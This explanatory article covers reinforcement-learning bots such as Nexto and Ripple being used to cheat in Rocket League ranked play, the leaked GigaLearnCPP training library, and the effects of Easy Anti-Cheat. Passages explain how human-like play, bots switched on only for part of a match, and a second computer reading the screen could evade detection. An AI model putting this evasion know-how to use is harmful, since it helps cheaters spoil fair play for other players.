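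A Reddit user asked whether BakkesMod, the modding tool that early versions of RLGym had relied on, would still work after the promised anti-cheat measures were introduced. Connors replied that the work was in its "early stages" and that he couldn't say more. More than three years later, Rocket League (2026) announced that online play on PC would require Easy Anti-Cheat, Epic's anti-cheat software, from 28 April 2026.

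## Did later restraint and anti-cheat software stop the bots?

Restraint did not stop the bots, and anti-cheat software seems only to have made them rarer. Nexto's makers withheld their stronger work, but by 2025 bots of unknown origin were playing in the highest ranks. Players reported far fewer bots after Easy Anti-Cheat (EAC) became compulsory for online play on PC in April 2026, though Psyonix has apparently published no figures to confirm the drop.

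### What Nexto's makers did next

RLGym's developers later acted in a way consistent with Psyonix's request, reported by Kotaku, to hold back strong bots. Nexto+ remains private, although Rolv-Arild says it may appear in RLBot tournaments. Tecko never became good enough to make releasing it a difficult decision. The makers have stopped work on the whole series.

Nexto is still available in the RLBot pack, a collection of bots for offline play. The pack also includes Necto and Toxic Nexto, which is as skilled as Nexto but insults its opponents and teammates. Removing Nexto would mainly have deprived offline players of a good practice partner, since cheaters already had copies.

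### Ripple

Nexto learned only by playing, but Rolv's later bot, Ripple, began by imitating people. Replays of human matches, available in an online database, record how the cars and the ball moved but not which controls the players pressed. Rolv therefore used a separate network to infer the controls from the physics before and after each moment. He applied it to about 37,000 hours of play by professionals and Supersonic Legends, then trained Ripple to do what those players had done.

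Ripple then moved on to self-play with PPO, as Nexto had. To stop it from drifting too far from human style, Rolv added a penalty for playing differently from the version that had only imitated people. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, usually calculated as

KL = Σₐ p(a) × ln( p(a) / h(a) )

where p(a) is the probability that Ripple now gives to action a, and h(a) is the probability that the imitating version gave it. Suppose the imitating version challenges for the ball half the time in some situation and waits the other half. If Ripple starts challenging 60 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. At 90 per cent it is about 0.37, which is 18 times as much. Small changes of style are cheap, but a large one has to bring in a lot of extra reward. Rolv reduced the weight of the penalty over time, so Ripple became freer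 to depart from human play as it improved.

Ripple has a delay of about 200 milliseconds because each action waits in a queue before the car carries it out. The network receives the queue's contents as input. Rolv expected the delay to make challenges and fakes work better against Ripple than they did against Nexto.

Ripple's training also focused on aerial play, where Nexto was weak. Many practice games began from positions in Supersonic Legend replays, and Rolv favoured those likely to lead to aerial play. He rewarded the bot for touching the ball high in the air, with extra reward for advanced moves such as the flip reset, in which a car regains its flip by touching the ball with its wheels in mid-air.

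Rolv doesn't offer Ripple's weights for download. He sends people who want to play against it to Rocket Host, a BakkesMod plugin that, according to BakkesPlugins, starts an external server for a player and their friends. If Ripple runs on that server, people can play against it without having the weights, and cheaters would have no file to copy.

The human style was meant to make practice fairer, but it would also make a cheating bot harder to spot. The KL divergence also measures how easily the bot can be detected. A detector given both sets of probabilities in the example above could calculate the odds that it is observing the changed bot rather than the human-like original. Each decision by the changed bot would raise the logarithm of those odds by the divergence, on average. To make the odds 1,000 times higher, the detector would need about 19 decisions from a bot that challenges 90 per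 cent of the time, but about 340 from one that challenges 60 per cent. A real detector would need more because it has only rough estimates of how people and bots behave.

PC Gamer speculated in January 2023 that future bots might imitate occasional human errors to avoid detection. Ripple's method could be used for this, although none of the reports of cheating mentions Ripple.

### A leak among the bot-builders

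Keeping software private did not always work. ZealanL, a bot developer, wrote most of GigaLearnCPP, a library for training Rocket League bots that only a few people were supposed to have. Alixthegreat writes in *GigaLearnCPP Leaked Version* that a trusted user with access to the code "decided to join the cheaters" and passed it around. Alixthegreat, who had been modifying the library for personal use, then published the leaked version.

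GigaLearn contains no trained bot, but it makes training one faster and easier. On its developer's machine, it collects practice data about ten times as fast as an earlier tool, RLGym-PPO, so a month of training would take about three days if data collection is the slow part. It also includes a working example and a system for tracking a bot's skill. GigaLearn supplies some of the expertise that, in Aech's view, made Nexto hard to replicate, but users still have to design the rewards.

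This is the closest documented link between the hobby and the later cheating, but it is weak, because Alixthegreat doesn't mention Nexto or identify any cheating bot trained with the library.

### Bots in the top ranks

Professional players led the complaints in 2025 and 2026, and at first they were more concerned about attacks on the game's servers than about bots. In November 2025 Axel "Vatira" Touret, a former world champion, started a campaign under the hashtag #RocketLeagueIsDead. Stewart (2025) explains in *Developers respond to Vatira's #RocketLeagueIsDead campaign* that cheaters had been tricking servers into doing so much extra work that everyone else disconnected and the cheater won by forfeit. The developers made the servers more resilient and stopped counting such wins. Some attackers then switched to distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood servers with data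 from many devices at once. These attacks disrupted qualifying matches for the Rocket League Championship Series (RLCS), the main professional competition.

The attacks make it harder to judge how good the bots were, because an account that wins by forfeit gains rating without having to play well. A high rank alone is therefore poor evidence of a strong bot.

Psyonix was already regularly removing cheaters from the global leaderboards, according to the August 2025 patch notes (Rocket League, 2025), but by the following spring bots had become a central complaint. In *Vatira calls for action*, Marsh describes bots that had perfected dribbles, flicks and flip resets. Most of them were in Grand Champion and Supersonic Legend matches. Vatira called the game's situation "dire" and said professionals were playing half or even a third as much as before. They had set up Discord servers to arrange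 their own matches, but this was hard to manage and couldn't bring together players from all over the world.

A few bots can affect many matches at the Supersonic Legend rank because so few people play there. In Season 22, 0.04 per cent of 2v2 players held that rank, or 400 in every million. Suppose 40 of those 400 accounts were bots, and the game filled each match at random from the 400. A human player would then meet at least one bot among the other three players in about 27 per cent of matches (1 − 0.9³). The same 40 bots would be hard to notice among the hundreds of thousands of people in the middle ranks.

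Epic had also just laid off about 1,000 people. Marsh reports, citing conversations that a content creator made public, that two of them had been reviewing clips in the professionals' Discord server and banning the accounts. Murty Shah, a senior product manager at Epic, told Vatira that further measures against bots were coming as soon as possible. Insider Gaming's *Vatira Pleads for Rocket League Bot Fixes After Epic Games Layoffs* gives a fuller version of the reply, in which Shah added that more staff were joining the server to handle reports and that ban waves were running continuously. Vatira appreciated the answer but said that players had been seeing the same pattern "for months, if not years".

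No published account traces these bots to Nexto. Their flip resets suggest that cheaters were not just running the 2022 file, since Nexto mostly stays on the ground. Somebody could have trained Nexto's weights further, or trained a new bot with a library such as GigaLearn. Marsh describes software that calculates the ball's path and the opponent's likely movements, but this is too general to show whether the bots came from Nexto.

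### The forecasts of January 2023

In January 2023, several people predicted how the bots would develop, and most were at least partly right. Aech expected someone to use RLGym to train a better bot than Nexto. Better bots appeared, though nobody has shown that the ones in ranked play came from RLGym. Reed Wilen, the professional who had described a match against a suspected bot, expected bots to learn to play in the air. By 2026 they were doing flip resets.

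Zealan, a bot developer, predicted that bots would be better than professionals within a couple of years. By spring 2026 bots were common enough in professionals' ranked matches to spoil their practice, but it is hard to judge whether the bots were better players because there is no published record of full matches between them and professionals. A bot that reaches the same rank as a professional may still lose to one, particularly if some of the bot's wins were forfeits.

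The AI researcher Ted Xiao had raised the possibility of an impasse, and early 2026 looked much like one, with continuous ban waves and professionals avoiding ranked play. Sergey Levine, who studies reinforcement learning at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested using learned agents to detect other learned agents. Psyonix now uses behavioural analysis, but it hasn't said whether a trained network performs it.

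### How Easy Anti-Cheat works

EAC can look for a bot's software as well as its style of play. B3N (2026), in *What Easy Anti-Cheat Means for Rocket League*, an article for the esports organisation Dignitas, explains that EAC detects altered game files and unauthorised programs. Part of it is a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe activity that ordinary programs can't see. EAC could therefore find a tool that reads the ball's position from the game and feeds it to a bot, even if the bot plays like a human.

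Behavioural detection uses player reports as well as EAC's own findings. According to the launch announcement from Rocket League, EAC also flags repeat offenders and people who return after a ban. This matters because the game is free, so a banned player can open another account. B3N adds that EAC can ban a player's hardware.

If EAC finds a violation during a match, it cancels the match and nobody's rating changes, whereas the bans of 2023 came after bots had already affected players' ratings. But a cheat developer whose match ends suddenly has a good idea of what caused it and can try something else. Psyonix also still uses ban waves, and says it has made those against bots more frequent.

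Players who switch a bot on for only part of a match are harder to catch. B3N reports that, according to many people in the community, such "bot togglers" appeared in an open qualifier for the RLCS, where administrators can't watch every series. Behavioural detectors need a long sample of the bot's play, but much of the driving they analysed would be the player's own, and someone who used a bot only for a few critical attacks might never provide enough. The software check still applies if the bot runs on the same computer as the game. A second computer could in principle process the screen image and send the controls, but a bot like Nexto would then have to estimate from video the exact positions it normally receives.

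Psyonix also promised a new method of detecting bots, which it called "significantly more accurate", for the quarter in which EAC launched, which ended in June 2026. Neither the June patch notes from Rocket League (2026) nor the August notes from Rocket League (2026) mention it. The method may have been late, or Psyonix may have introduced it quietly to avoid warning cheaters.

### What it cost other players

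EAC blocks all mods in online play, and many more people used mods than are ever likely to have used bots. The main mod lost was BakkesMod, which added features such as match statistics and a more varied training mode. Its creator, Bakkes, said that over 750,000 people used it a day and that the community had submitted more than 800 plugins in the past few years, according to PC Gamer's *Easy Anti-Cheat arrives in Rocket League*. He stopped updating it when EAC arrived, so it does not work with versions of the game released on or after 28 April. Bakkes and his main contributors had already moved on from the game and lost the drive to support the mod, so EAC was only part of the reason.

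Rolv's method for playing Ripple uses Rocket Host, which depends on BakkesMod, so it has probably stopped working for anyone with an up-to-date game. If so, the measure against cheating bots also blocked access to a bot that its maker had designed to be a fairer opponent and had not released for copying.

Players can still turn EAC off and use mods offline, so RLBot's hobbyists can continue there. Epic Games' *Easy Anti-Cheat is now available in Rocket League* lists training, replays and matches over a local network among the permitted uses, but private online matches require EAC. Psyonix has built some of the most popular mod features into the game, including a display of the player's rating. It also offered tournament organisers, who used mods to add graphics to broadcasts, a new way to get data from the game. In a February statement reproduced in GamingOnLinux's *Rocket League is adding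 Easy Anti-Cheat* (2026), Psyonix said it could let specific accounts play online without EAC.

The software also caused some problems. Epic acknowledged in *Why am I experiencing crashes, latency and launch issues* that it was investigating these faults, and the August patch fixed one that had stopped some people from starting the game. PC Gamer's reporter found no drop in frame rate in a test, and most players seemed not to notice one. The kernel driver is a more lasting concern, because a flaw in a program with that much access can expose the whole computer. B3N mentions an EAC vulnerability found in December 2025, with a severity score of 8.5 out of 10, which an update has since fixed.

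Anti-cheat software may also ban players by mistake. *Apex Legends Reverses About 1,000 Incorrect Bans After Anti-Cheat Error* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that an anti-cheat update to the shooter *Apex Legends* wrongly banned about 1,000 players in November 2026. The game's developer switched off the faulty detection and reversed the bans. No similar mistake has been reported in Rocket League.

### Did it work?

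Early reports were positive. One player quoted by PC Gamer said EAC had "completely cleared out" the bots used for win trading, in which accounts arrange to lose to each other. B3N wrote in June that suspicious accounts were disappearing quickly and that bots had become much less frequent in matches above a rating of about 2,000, the level where the professionals had complained about them.

But both reports are impressions from the first weeks, and B3N thought it might be too soon to call EAC a success. Cheat developers had little time to adapt. Psyonix was also running ban waves more often, so any decline might not be due to EAC alone.

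Psyonix could answer much of this question by publishing figures. Gaijin, the developer of the combat game *War Thunder*, announced 3,200 bans for bots and cheat software since its previous update (Kicevski, 2026, *War Thunder Bans 3,200 Accounts for Bots and Cheat Software*). Chess.com reported more than 100,000 account closures a month in its *Fair Play Update* (2025), and EA gives monthly figures for *Battlefield 6*. Psyonix has apparently published nothing comparable.

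A count of bans would still be hard to interpret, because it rises when cheating increases or when detection improves. The share of ranked matches with a bot would be more useful, especially for the top ranks before and after 28 April. To calculate it, Psyonix would have to estimate how many bots it had missed, perhaps by having experts review a random sample of matches.
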